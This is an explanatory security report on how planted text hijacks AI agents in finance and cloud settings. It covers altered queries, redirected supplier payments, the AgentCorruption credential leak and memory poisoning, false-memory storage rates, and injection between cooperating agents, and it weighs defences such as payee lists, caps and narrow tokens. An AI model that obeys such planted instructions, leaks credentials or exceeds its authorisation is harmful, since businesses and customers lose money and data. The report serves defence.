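For example, a retailer asks its agent for each supplier's refund rate before renewing contracts. Customers returned 90 of one supplier's 900 orders for a refund, a rate of 10 per cent. The supplier has planted an instruction in its product notes that makes the agent's query leave out 60 refunds for damaged goods. The agent reports a rate of 3.3 per cent, and the retailer renews the contract. Every row in the result is genuine, and the log shows an ordinary query from an authorised account.

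The agent could also run the right query and then write the wrong number in its answer. Strictly speaking, only altering the query is hijacking, but the retailer loses the same amount of money either way.

Attackers can also corrupt the underlying records. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a Zenity demonstration in which planted entries in a customer database made Salesforce's Einstein agent redirect customer contacts to the attacker's domain. Anyone who later relied on those contact details would have been misled, even if they never used the agent. The agent needs write access for this attack to work, so read-only permissions help against it.

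The evidence for altered answers is less direct than the evidence for theft. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* reports Microsoft's warning that hidden instructions can change or bias a summary. Microsoft's example, in which a finance analyst receives a link to what looks like a trusted news site, is hypothetical. Google's web search and the 2026 hijacking competition both included attempts to influence what an assistant tells its user, but neither measured how often a company's agent returns a false figure. EchoLeak and the 2026 database and spreadsheet flaws concern stolen or deleted data rather than altered answers.

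The retailer could measure this by preparing questions with known answers, asking the agent each one with and without planted text in the records, and comparing the figures. For important decisions, it could also calculate the refund rate with a saved query that the agent can't edit, and have ordinary software copy the result into the report. The model could still describe the number misleadingly, but the reader would see the correct number beside the description.

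## Agents that change financial records and move money

Agents in finance departments edit the records a company uses to pay people, and some also send the payments. They can therefore do harm more directly than an analytics agent that reports a false refund rate, which does harm only when somebody acts on the figure. Other agents trade or hold cryptocurrency, and a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

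### An invoice from arrival to payment

Accounts payable is the department that pays a company's suppliers. Suppose the paper supplier from the first section sends an invoice for $50,000. The table shows the steps between the invoice's arrival and its payment, and what the company might let an agent do at each step.

| Step | The agent's ordinary work | What a hijacked agent could do |
|---|---|---|
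| Read | Copy the supplier, amount and due date into the ledger | Enter a different amount |
| Match | Compare the invoice with the order and the delivery note | Report a match where there is none |
| Amend supplier records | Update addresses, contacts and bank details | Replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's |
| Approve | Approve small invoices and prepare larger ones for a manager | Approve a false invoice or describe it misleadingly |
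| Pay | Send approved payments to the bank | Pay the attacker directly |

Payment software usually pays the account listed in the supplier's record, not the one printed on the invoice. An owner may see payment as the dangerous step and withhold only that permission, but a hijacked agent could still redirect money by changing the supplier's record.

Suppose a hijacked agent replaces the account number in that record on 3 March. The supplier's genuine invoice arrives a week later, and it matches the order and the delivery note because the firm did order and receive the paper. A manager sees the right supplier and amount and a complete match, and approves the invoice. At the end of the month, the payment software sends $50,000 to the attacker.

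The manager and the software both worked as they should. The monthly comparison with the bank statement won't reveal the problem either, because the ledger shows a $50,000 payment and $50,000 left the account. The first warning may be a reminder from the unpaid supplier weeks later. The agent never had permission to pay anyone, but it was still able to cause this payment.

### Unauthorised payments in India

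In November 2026, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), a government agency, warned of attacks that had worked in much the same way. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), attackers changed business records or approval relationships and then used legitimate payment processes to move the money. The victims included banks, technology firms that support government-linked payments, and platforms that pay vendors and partners. The transactions raised no alert. CERT-In blamed blind spots in how organisations verify payments, reconcile accounts and review changes to records.

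The advisory describes AI-assisted attackers who abused business records and approvals, but it does not describe attackers hijacking a company's own agent. It therefore supports only the second half of the paper-supplier example, in which a changed record leads to a payment. It provides no evidence of how often planted text causes the change.

CERT-In didn't give the amount stolen or name a culprit. Another government body, the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, reported unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees. It said intruders exploited unpatched or misconfigured servers and moved money through disbursement systems and their programming interfaces. CERT-In emphasises abuse of business applications rather than direct attacks on payment interfaces, so the two bodies may be describing different incidents.

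In another advisory, CERT-In said AI tools had cut the time between break-in and final impact from days to a few hours. At that speed, a weekly review of changed records would come too late unless the company held back payments to the changed accounts.

### Hijacking and deception

A false invoice can cost a company money without containing any instruction to the agent. Suppose a stranger bills the company $900 for a directory listing that nobody ordered. If the agent enters the invoice and the company pays it, the agent has done its assigned task but was deceived by a false document, as human clerks were long before companies used agents.

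Whether a false letter deceives an agent or hijacks it depends on what the agent was authorized to do, so the wording alone isn't enough to tell. For example, a letter might falsely say that a supplier has changed banks. An agent assigned to process such letters has been deceived if it updates the bank details, but an agent assigned only to enter one invoice has been hijacked if it does the same.

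*SoK*, a 2026 survey of agents in commerce and finance (not the 2025 survey with the same short title), similarly distinguishes planted text that triggers a transaction from false data that corrupts a decision. For false data, it recommends checking where the data came from and comparing it with other sources.

Measures against hijacking may do nothing about deception. A filter that looks for instructions would find none in the directory invoice, and a model that ignored every planted instruction could still recommend paying it. Attack success rates don't measure this risk. It helps to compare the invoice with information the sender doesn't control, such as the firm's own orders and delivery notes. But that comparison doesn't protect the paper supplier's account, because the paper was real. Checks on the bank account help in both cases, since they don't depend on why somebody tried to change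 it.

### What a payment cap is worth

Suppose attackers send a company 200 hostile invoices a year, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of making the agent pay $50,000 to the attacker. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent, as with the 200 attacks in the section on testing. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.005 = 1, so the expected loss is $50,000 a year.

Now suppose the payment system rejects any payment above $5,000 from the agent. Attackers succeed just as often, but each success costs the company a tenth as much. To reduce its expected loss as much without a cap, the company would need a model that attackers hijack a tenth as often.

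| Success rate per invoice | Loss per success | Chance of at least one success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50,000 | 63% | $50,000 |
| 0.5% | $5,000 | 63% | $5,000 |
| 0.05% | $50,000 | 10% | $5,000 |

The expected loss is an average, and the loss in most years would differ from it. Without the cap, the company would lose nothing in about 37 per cent of years, exactly $50,000 in another 37 per cent, and $100,000 or more in the remaining 26 per cent.

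These figures depend on several assumptions. The 0.5 per cent is the lowest rate from the 2026 competition, and this company's agent could do much better or worse. The 200 is invented. The calculation also assumes that the company recovers nothing.

The 63 per cent figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 200 invoices carry the same text, the attempts might all succeed or all fail. In the extreme case, the company has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing $10 million and a 99.5 per cent chance of losing nothing. The expected loss is still $50,000, but losing all 200 payments might bankrupt a firm that could survive losing one.

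The value of the cap depends on each successful attack producing only one payment. If a hijacked agent can send ten payments of $5,000, the cap saves nothing, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total.

Even a daily limit on the agent's payments would not have helped in the paper-supplier case, because the agent only changed a record and the company's own software sent the $50,000. The software would have sent another payment the next month if nobody had noticed. The company could reduce this risk by limiting the total it sends to any recently added or changed account.

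The cap also forces genuine invoices above $5,000 onto another route, usually through a person. That route will carry some risk, which the calculation leaves out.

### Protecting the supplier record

The simplest protection for the paper supplier is to stop any agent that reads incoming documents from changing bank details. The agent can still flag a letter about a new account, and an employee can make the change through a separate system. Having a second agent make the change is less secure, because one attack might compromise both agents if they share the same underlying model. *SoK* makes this point about schemes that require several agents to agree.

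The employee can be deceived too, so the company should confirm the change with the supplier before it takes effect. The employee should use a phone number that the company already had, because a number in the letter may belong to the attacker. The company also needs to protect the stored number. If the agent can edit contact details, an attacker could have it replace the number before sending the false letter. Confirmation also fails if the attacker has taken over the supplier's phone or mailbox.

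A waiting period holds payments to a changed account for perhaps ten days. During that time, the company sends notice of the change to the supplier's old address, and the supplier can object before any money leaves. The delay is useless if nobody sends or reads the notice, and it inconveniences suppliers who really have changed banks.

A payee list restricts payments to accounts the company has approved. A fixed list would have blocked the attacks that misused the bill-paying function in Alhindi's experiment. At many companies, however, the supplier database is the payee list, so an agent that can edit supplier records can add an account to it. The list has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

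Many banks in Britain and the euro area also compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a transfer. This check could reveal that the account belongs to someone else, provided the payment software stops on a mismatch or a person investigates.

The table compares these measures for three attacks: a planted instruction that makes the agent change an account, a false letter that an employee or agent believes, and an invoice for goods nobody ordered.

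| Safeguard | Planted instruction | False letter | Invoice for unordered goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing invoices with orders and deliveries | No help | No help | Stops it |
| No agent access to bank details | Stops it | Helps only if the employee checks | No help |
| Confirmation through a known contact | Stops it | Stops it | No help |
| Waiting period with notice to the supplier | Stops it if the supplier responds | Stops it if the supplier responds | No help |
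| Payee list the agent cannot edit | Stops it | Helps only if somebody checks additions | Stops it unless the sender is on the list |
| Cap on the agent's own payments | No help | No help | Limits the loss if the agent pays |

### Trading agents and cryptocurrency wallets

A company can sometimes recover a mistaken bank transfer if it notices quickly, but cryptocurrency transfers are usually final once the network confirms them. Any waiting period or limit therefore has to apply before the transfer is made. *SoK* focuses on agents that control money with only periodic human review or none.

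These agents read a lot of untrusted content. A trading agent may follow news and social media, and one that trades cryptocurrency may also read token names, contract descriptions and transaction notes. Almost anyone can create a token and choose its name. Some agents also save what they read to memory, where false information could influence trades weeks later.

An attacker can profit from a trading agent without receiving a payment from it. For example, the attacker could buy a little-traded token, plant text that makes agents buy it too, and sell at the higher price. Each agent trades through a legitimate exchange, so a list of approved payees would not stop the trades. A limit on how much each agent may put into any one asset would reduce the loss.

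Filtering is harder in trading than in an accounts department. In an example from *SoK*, a filter might remove a headline about a crash as manipulation, although the agent needs to know about the crash. Agents built on similar models may also react to the same false story in the same way, and their trades could together move the price even if each trade is within its owner's limits. *SoK* therefore argues that limits on individual agents can't prevent such a swing, and suggests measures by the exchange, such as automatic pauses in trading.

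#### Keeping the key away from the model

A cryptocurrency wallet has a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers. If planted text makes an agent send one bad transfer, the wallet loses that amount, but if the agent reveals the key, the attacker can bypass the owner's limits on the agent and empty the wallet from any computer.

*SoK* recommends keeping the signing key strictly separate from the model. Separate software holds the key, checks each proposed transfer against fixed rules and signs only those that pass. Some wallets can enforce spending limits on the blockchain, where a hijacked agent can't remove them, but the owner must pay a fee and wait to change them. The extra checks also take time, which matters more for a fast-trading agent than for one that adjusts a portfolio once a week.

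*SoK* ranks planted text that triggers a transaction among the most immediate risks. It draws on 142 works, including research papers, protocol documents and incident reports. It doesn't itemise losses, so it doesn't show how much money attackers have taken this way.

#### Two losses and their causes

In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency on the social network X, sent an attacker 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. The developer who maintains AIXBT said an intruder had gained access to the agent's control dashboard and queued the instructions there. By that account, the loss came from stolen access, not hijacking. A stronger login might have prevented it and a transfer limit would have reduced it, but filtering the posts AIXBT read would not have helped.

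In November 2024, a player won about $47,000 from Freysa, an agent whose developers had told it never to release its prize money. People paid to send it messages, and the winner misled it about what its payout function did. This was direct prompt injection, because the player was the agent's user and typed the messages to it, and the game invited such attempts. Freysa shows that an instruction to the model is a poor way to protect money. But neither case is evidence of how often text planted by a third party leads an agent to empty a wallet.

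### Signed payment mandates

In the first invoice example, the ledger had no information showing whether a request came from the clerk or from a paragraph in a document. A payment mandate could supply some of that information. It is a record of what a customer has authorised, digitally signed with the customer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key was used to sign the record and that nobody has altered it since.

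Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with two main kinds of mandate. In one, a customer who is present signs the exact basket and price. In the other, a customer who wants the agent to buy something later signs limits in advance, such as the kind of product and the highest price. The merchant and the payment company can then compare the purchase with what the customer signed.

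According to *SoK*, separating the statement of what the customer wants from the payment is useful because software can compare the two before money moves. The paper also describes the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments companies Stripe and Tempo, which can tie a payment to the exact contents of a request so that an attacker can't reuse a valid authorisation for a different purchase. In early 2026, *SoK* rated the Machine Payments Protocol the most mature of the systems it compared and described AP2 as a proposal without a widely adopted implementation.

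How much a mandate protects depends on what it specifies. If the paper company's customer signs a mandate for $50,000 to a specific account number before the attack, the payment system can reject a payment to the attacker's account. If the mandate names only the supplier, the payment software will look up the account number in the altered record and the payment will go through.

A valid signature also leaves several things unproven:

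- It doesn't prove that the customer wanted the purchase. A hijacked agent might have filled the basket, and the customer might have signed it without looking closely.
- It doesn't prove that the document behind the payment was true. A manager can sign a mandate to pay for goods that never existed.
- It doesn't prove that the agent chose well within its limits. With a mandate for headphones under $200, planted text could still steer the agent to a dishonest seller charging $199.
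- It doesn't prove that the customer used the key. An intruder may have stolen it, and an agent that can use the key freely can sign its own mandates.

*SoK* lists protecting the agent's decisions as outside AP2's scope. Mandates work best against changes made to a payment after the agent has made the right decision. If false data or planted text has changed the decision itself, the mandate's signature does not stop the bad payment and makes it harder to dispute.

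### Banks restrict their customers' agents

In October 2026, several of the largest US banks limited what outside agents could do in customers' accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) summarises reports by the Financial Times and CNBC. Citi said it didn't let third-party agents log in or make transactions, though customers could give some outside services read-only access. Bank of America said it was limiting agents until it worked out who was liable for the payments they authorised, and that a person should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan said it would block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready, citing the risk of thousands of "rogue agents".

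Mills (2026) reported in the Axios story *Scoop*, relying mostly on unnamed sources, that banks had already found unauthorised agents in customers' accounts. Customers had generally given the agents their own logins, which broke most banks' rules but was not an intrusion. Some agents had also appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. That might have been hijacking, but Mills's sources said many banks couldn't tell whether a customer had directed an agent's activity. Mills gives no confirmed case of hijacking and no figure for money lost. Sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and the bank said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

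The banks have a financial reason, as well as a security one, to keep agents out: an agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays more interest. According to Albu's article, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3 per cent on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The security concern is still reasonable, since a bank that sees only a valid login can't detect a planted instruction. But the financial interest is a reason to ask whether a narrower measure, such as a payee list or a cap, would have been enough.

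Most banks already allow read-only access or are moving towards it. Read-only access prevents a hijacked agent from making a transfer through that connection, but the agent can still expose the customer's balance and transaction history.

#### Who bears the loss

In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, Wells Fargo tells customers that it may treat requests from an outside AI tool as their own. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes stricter wording from the agreement itself, where transactions submitted by an agent are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The terms took effect on 24 November and also cover business banking.

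Under Citi's terms, customers who give an outside agent access must bear the loss even if somebody hacks the agent, 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens have made similar changes, according to the same article. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, points out that the banks tightened their terms while building their own assistants. Wells Fargo also holds customers responsible for what anyone they let into their accounts does through the bank's own AI tools.

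A bank's terms can't override consumers' rights under US law, so the dispute is partly about Regulation E, the federal rules that limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives someone access, such as a relative, is liable for transfers that exceed the authority given, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. In *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, Beliūnas (2026) argues that sharing a password with an agent can shift the loss to the customer under Regulation E.

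A customer whose agent was hijacked could argue that the transfer came from a stranger. In 2021, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that when a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing a password and then uses it, the transfer counts as unauthorised. A hijacked agent's transfer is hard to classify because the customer chose to give the agent access, as they might a relative, but a fraudster decided where the money went. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect such transactions to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

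Regulators have not settled the question. According to Albu, the Federal Reserve declined to comment, while regulators privately welcomed the restrictions and officials thought the law might need clarifying. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting liability to customers.

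Companies have less protection than consumers because Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. A firm that gives an agent its bank login may have to bear the whole loss if the agent is hijacked, so it should check its contract before sharing the login. It could also ask the bank for a separate login with its own payee list and daily limit, which the bank would enforce even if the agent were hijacked.

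Even with clear rules, someone would have to prove what the customer had allowed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised. A signed mandate would give the bank a record of that authorisation and could show that the agent had exceeded its limits. It would not determine who pays when planted text makes the agent buy from an attacker's shop at a price the customer had approved.

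## Limiting credentials and stopping spread between agents

A separate bank login with its own daily limit confines one agent at one bank. A firm with several agents also has to stop a hijacking of one from spreading to the others. Suppose the online shop with the support agent adds a second agent that pays its suppliers. The payment agent never reads customers' tickets, so the shop assumes that strangers can't influence it. A customer who hijacks the support agent could still do so in three ways:

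- **Credentials.** The support agent may be able to read a password or token that also works on the payment agent or the payment system.
- **Memory.** The support agent may save planted text as a note. A later session, or another agent that shares the notes, may treat it as the shop's own information.
- **Messages.** The support agent may pass a dispute to the payment agent, with the planted text inside a message that seems to come from within the company.

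Each of these adds to the support agent's reach, meaning everything an attacker could access by starting from that agent. In October 2026, researchers showed how much an attacker could reach with a single agent's credentials.

### AgentCorruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, lets customers run their own agents on its Bedrock AgentCore service. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine and acts under a role, a named set of permissions. The platform gives the machine temporary credentials for that role.

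Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security company Zenity, published the AgentCorruption attack on 8 October. The attack starts with a chat with a public agent, such as a support chatbot. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the researchers built a simple agent from standard parts and got it to reveal its own credentials through the chat alone. The credentials also worked outside Amazon's platform. Two different tools gave the same result, so Zenity located the failure "at the platform level, not the tool level".

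The role determined what an intruder could do next. The default role covered every AgentCore agent in the same customer account and region (a group of Amazon's data centres). With it, the researchers could find all those agents, download their source code, send requests to internal agents that were never meant to be public, and read users' private conversations. They could also retrieve keys and tokens for outside services that the agents used.

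The role also let them change the agents' memories. They planted entries telling other agents to take further instructions from an address the attacker controlled. These entries stay until someone removes them, whereas stolen credentials expire within hours. An employee could keep using a familiar company agent without knowing that an attacker was directing it.

The first step was direct prompt injection, because the attacker typed the request. But the agents with altered memories were hijacked in the full sense, since their users had asked for nothing unusual. The researchers used their own test agent, and Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no known criminal use of the attack.

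#### Amazon's changes and its view of the flaw

The dates in this table are Zenity's, as Cornelißen reports them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports to AWS that an agent can be made to reveal its credentials |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the broad default role |
| 14 February | AWS starts all new agents with a stricter method of issuing credentials |
| 25 February | AWS says it is working on the cause, with the role unchanged |
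| 12 April | AWS closes the first report as "informative" |
| 22 June | Zenity checks again and finds the role unchanged |
| 29 September | Zenity finds the role much narrower |
| 8 October | Zenity publishes the attack |

The narrower role no longer lets an agent call other agents, read their private conversations or fetch secrets from AWS's secret store. Zenity doesn't know when AWS made the change. Zenity's report about the role was already more than five months old on 22 June.

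AWS does not consider the flaw a vulnerability. According to Cornelißen, a spokesperson told two news outlets that the research described "expected and documented behavior". AWS has a point, because customers could always write a narrower role, which would have confined the damage to one agent. But customers who did nothing got the broad role, and AWS advertised "Instant Setup" as a benefit of having its toolkit create roles automatically. AWS also later narrowed the default role, which suggests the old one was too broad.

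Zenity has a commercial interest in the dispute, as it announced a security product for AgentCore on 2 December 2025, about three weeks before its first report to AWS (Zenity, 2025). However, Unit 42, a competitor, found much the same problem. It reported that Amazon's starter toolkit created roles with privileges across the whole account, and named the result "Agent God Mode". In *Cracks in the Bedrock*, part of the same research, Hadad (2026) also reported the weakness in how the platform issued credentials. According to AppSec Labs' *there is no safe starter kit*, AWS responded to Unit 42 by stating in its documentation that the defaults were "for development and testing only".

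The disagreement over the word "vulnerability" matters in practice because many security scanners rely on the public catalogue of software flaws. Spcnet.it found no entry for AgentCorruption there, so a scanner may not flag an agent that still has the old role. Narrowing a default doesn't necessarily change roles that customers have already created, so anyone who set up an AgentCore agent before October 2026 should check what its role permits.

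### Planted memories

Zenity's researchers needed stolen credentials to write to the agents' memories, but an attacker who can get an agent to save a planted sentence doesn't need any. In 2025, eSecurity Planet quoted Zenity's claim that its AgentFlayer attacks could persist in an agent's memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of attack works.

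In the tests, the attacker controls only a document that the user asks an assistant to read. The document is meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, for example that they always want exported files uploaded to a certain site. The attack succeeds if the assistant stores the memory, retrieves it in a later session, and acts on it.

The researchers tested the first stage with 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including legal filings, code and financial transcripts. The memory was meant to change what the assistant said in 500 pairs and what it did in the other 200. The researchers used the same attack wording for every pair, so an attacker would not have to write a new attack for each document. They tested the later stages with 400 of the memories, in new conversations without the document. Half of these tests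 concerned actions and took place in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8 per cent of the false memories and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 up to 95 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories about actions. Once a session had retrieved a memory, the assistant took the attacker's action in 60 to 89 per cent of tests, depending on the model. This figure is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives the same range for retrieval instead. The full three-stage attack worked in 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of the conversation tests when a separate program managed the memory. In tests of actions on tasks close to the attacker's goal, it worked in up to 66 per cent.

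The test was realistic in that the attacker could not see the assistant's memory or take part in the later conversation. The researchers also tried to preserve each product's own way of handling documents and memories. But they tested the later stages on every model, regardless of how often it stored false memories. A high rate of acting on retrieved memories is therefore weak evidence of danger to users of a model like Sonnet 4.6, which rarely stores false ones. A simulation also cannot show how often real users will make requests that retrieve the false memory.

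#### Why the write matters most

Let s be the probability that the agent stores the false memory, r the probability that a relevant later session retrieves it, and u the probability that the agent then acts on it. Storage happens once, but every relevant session is another chance for retrieval and use. If the sessions are independent, the probability of at least one harmful action in k of them is:

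s × [1 − (1 − ru)ᵏ]

Suppose s is 95 per cent, r is 70 per cent and u is 75 per cent. The values for r and u are invented. The attack then has about a 50 per cent chance of working in one session and a 93 per cent chance over five. If s is only 7.5 per cent, Sonnet 4.6's rate for memories about actions, those chances fall to about 4 and 7 per cent. As the number of sessions grows, the probability approaches s. For someone who uses the agent every day, a model that stores half as many false memories therefore halves the chance of harm, but acting on them half as often only delays the harm.

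### Messages between agents

In some systems, one agent divides a job among several others and collects their results. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a system of six agents that analyses companies' financial filings. An orchestrator assigns the work, and the other five retrieve documents, run calculations, analyse the results, check them against regulations and write the output. If a document contains an instruction to approve every request and the compliance agent follows it, the orchestrator receives an approval from a trusted source and passes it on without checking it again.

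Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each. They counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted scope. Attacks in the text that tools returned succeeded 43 per cent of the time, attacks in messages between agents 31 per cent, attacks on the orchestrator's coordination 28 per cent, and direct attacks by the user 19 per cent. Four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one kind of attack, despite instructions to refuse unauthorised requests.

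The table shows how often the three indirect kinds of attack worked when the researchers added safeguards outside the model.

| Safeguard | Text from tools | Messages between agents | Attacks on the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model only | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters on everything entering or leaving an agent | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
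| Tools limited to each agent's role | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual messages | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Limiting each agent's tools blocked every attempt to use a tool outside the agent's role, but attacks through tool text still worked 34 per cent of the time. Such limits don't stop an agent from misusing a power it needs for its job, as when a compliance agent approves a bad request.

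The result for signed messages is harder to accept as reported. A signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, so signatures should stop forged messages. But if planted text has hijacked the sender, its poisoned message will still carry a valid signature. The rest of the drop from 31 to 2.8 per cent must therefore depend on the record of origin, or on how the researchers built the attacks.

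Paul and Nandy report that the four safeguards together reduced attack success from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. These overall figures also need to be read with care, because the results they report for the separate categories average about 3.2 per cent.

All three models tested dated from 2024, and the researchers reported each attack's rate for the model that did worst, so the rates without safeguards may be too high for current models. The rates with safeguards may be too low, because the researchers refined their attacks against the agents' instructions, not against the four safeguards. CAISI's tests showed that new attacks can succeed much more often.

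### Safeguards, in the order to add them

Owners can limit all three kinds of spread with ordinary access controls, most of which are much older than agents. The first few controls below restrict what a hijacked agent can do under its own name, and the later ones limit what it can pass on.

#### A separate identity for each agent

If each agent has its own role, a hijacked support agent can't use the payment agent's permissions, and the logs show which of the two made a request. Spcnet.it advises that the role also not let the agent list or call other agents. In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust advised giving an agent no role in the cloud account if it needs no access to it, after finding two flaws in AgentCore's software kit. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how either flaw could allow untrusted content to trigger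 commands in an agent's isolated environment. The isolation held, but an intruder could take the credentials of any role attached to that environment, and the damage depended on what the role permitted.

Someone has to write a role for every agent and keep it up to date. AWS suggests generating roles from records of what each agent has used, and setting a maximum set of permissions that still applies if someone later loosens the role. Usage records miss rare tasks, though, so a role based on three months of activity might stop an agent from closing the annual accounts.

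The attacker can still do anything the agent's own role permits, and narrow roles can combine in ways that nobody intended. Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) reports a claim by the vendor Skyhawk Security that its testing tool took over a company's entire AWS organisation from a low-privilege starting point. Skyhawk says every permission along the way was valid and intentional. Outsiders can't check the claim because the company is unnamed, and Skyhawk sells the tool. Still, a review of one role at a time would miss this kind of path, which a search for everything an agent can reach should find. AWS is developing its own automated checks. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* reported in December that a system called Greenlight examines agents' access controls by automated logical proof instead of trial attacks.

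#### Access delegated from the user

An agent with its own identity still has the same permissions for every user it serves. With delegated access, the agent receives a token that identifies both itself and the user it is working for, and the connected system allows only actions that both are permitted to take. An employee who can't see the payroll can't see it through the agent either, and neither can an attacker who hijacks the agent during that employee's session. Row-level permissions apply this kind of limit to database records, and delegation extends it to mailboxes, file stores and other systems.

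Every connected system has to support such tokens, and older software may not. An agent that works overnight has no user present to delegate permissions. Delegation can also increase the danger, because a finance director's agent with all of the director's access could do more harm than one with a narrow service account. The company should therefore delegate only part of a user's permissions. Even then, the token limits the agent to what the user may do, not to what the user asked for, so it would not have stopped the agent in Li's supercomputing example.

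In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence at NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents. The paper, which was open for comment until April, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, including how a user delegates authority to an agent and how a company records the agent's actions. The paper sets no requirements, so a vendor's claim to follow it doesn't show that a product is secure.

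#### Short-lived, narrow tokens

A token can be limited to a task as well as to a user. To handle the broken lamp, the shop's support agent could receive a token that permits one refund of up to $60 on that order and expires after ten minutes. If the agent then followed a planted instruction to refund other orders, the refund system would reject the requests. A thief would also gain little from stealing the token, whereas someone was able to use Cline's npm token a week after the company believed it had revoked it.

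Expiry alone is weak protection against software that acts quickly. The credentials in AgentCorruption lasted only hours, but that was long enough to plant memories with no expiry date. A narrow scope protects more but is harder to set, because someone or something has to decide which actions each request needs. If the model decides after reading the ticket, planted text can make it request a wider token. Ordinary software should set the scope from information the attacker can't change, such as the order number and the price paid. Narrow tokens can also interrupt long jobs when they expire, and no agent can work while the system that issues them is down.

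#### Secrets held by a separate broker

Many agents need passwords or keys for outside services, and a separate program called a broker can hold them. The agent sends its request to the broker without a credential, and the broker checks it, adds the key and forwards the request. The key never reaches the model, so planted text can't make the model reveal it. The coding agents in Guan's tests leaked credentials stored on the same machine, which a broker would have kept elsewhere.

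A broker differs from a vault that gives secrets to any program with permission to request them. Some of the keys that Zenity's researchers retrieved were in AWS's secret store, but the default role allowed agents to fetch them, so storing them separately did not protect them.

A hijacked agent can still send a harmful request through the broker unless the broker's rules block it. The broker is also a valuable target because it holds every agent's keys, and if it fails, all the agents stop working. A small firm may reasonably start by giving the broker only the two or three keys that could do the most damage, such as those for payments and software releases.

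#### A list of permitted network destinations

In the AgentCorruption demonstration, the agent sent its credentials to a server the researchers controlled. The transfer would have failed if the network had let the agent connect only to a short list of approved services. The same list could keep an agent from taking further instructions from an attacker's site. It should also block services inside the platform that the agent has no reason to contact, because the credentials came from an internal service.

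The list can't block every route. A public chatbot has to reply to strangers, so an attacker might ask it to include the credentials in its answer. Approved services may pass data on, as Microsoft's did in EchoLeak. The platform's isolation may also have gaps. Hadad found that AgentCore's sandbox for running code, which was supposed to have no access to outside networks, could still exchange data with them.

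An agent that uses five company systems needs only a short allowlist that rarely changes, but an agent that does research on the open web can't have a useful one. It may be better to divide that work between agents, so that the one that browses has no credentials worth stealing.

#### Separate accounts for public and internal agents

AgentCorruption spread through one account and region. If the shop had kept its public support agent in one cloud account and its payment agent in another, the default role would have given access to the other public agents but not to the payment agent. This safeguard doesn't depend on every role being written correctly. AWS also recommends organisation-wide rules that block actions no agent should take, whatever its own role permits.

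With two accounts, staff have to manage two sets of settings, logs and bills, and build a connection wherever the agents need to exchange data. Each connection lets some attacks through again. If the support agent can send refund disputes to the payment agent, planted text can go with them, even though the two agents share no credentials. The shop could limit each connection to an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. The payment agent would then never read a customer's words, though a hijacked support agent could still send a false amount.

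#### Controlled writes to memory

The simplest control is to stop an agent from saving anything to memory once it has read untrusted content in a session. This would have blocked the attacks that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, but it would also make memory almost useless to an agent that reads email all day. A company could instead show users each new memory before the agent saves it, keep separate memories for each user and agent, or let only an administrator save standing instructions. Users may still approve a malicious memory if it looks harmless, as a sentence about where someone likes to keep their files often does.

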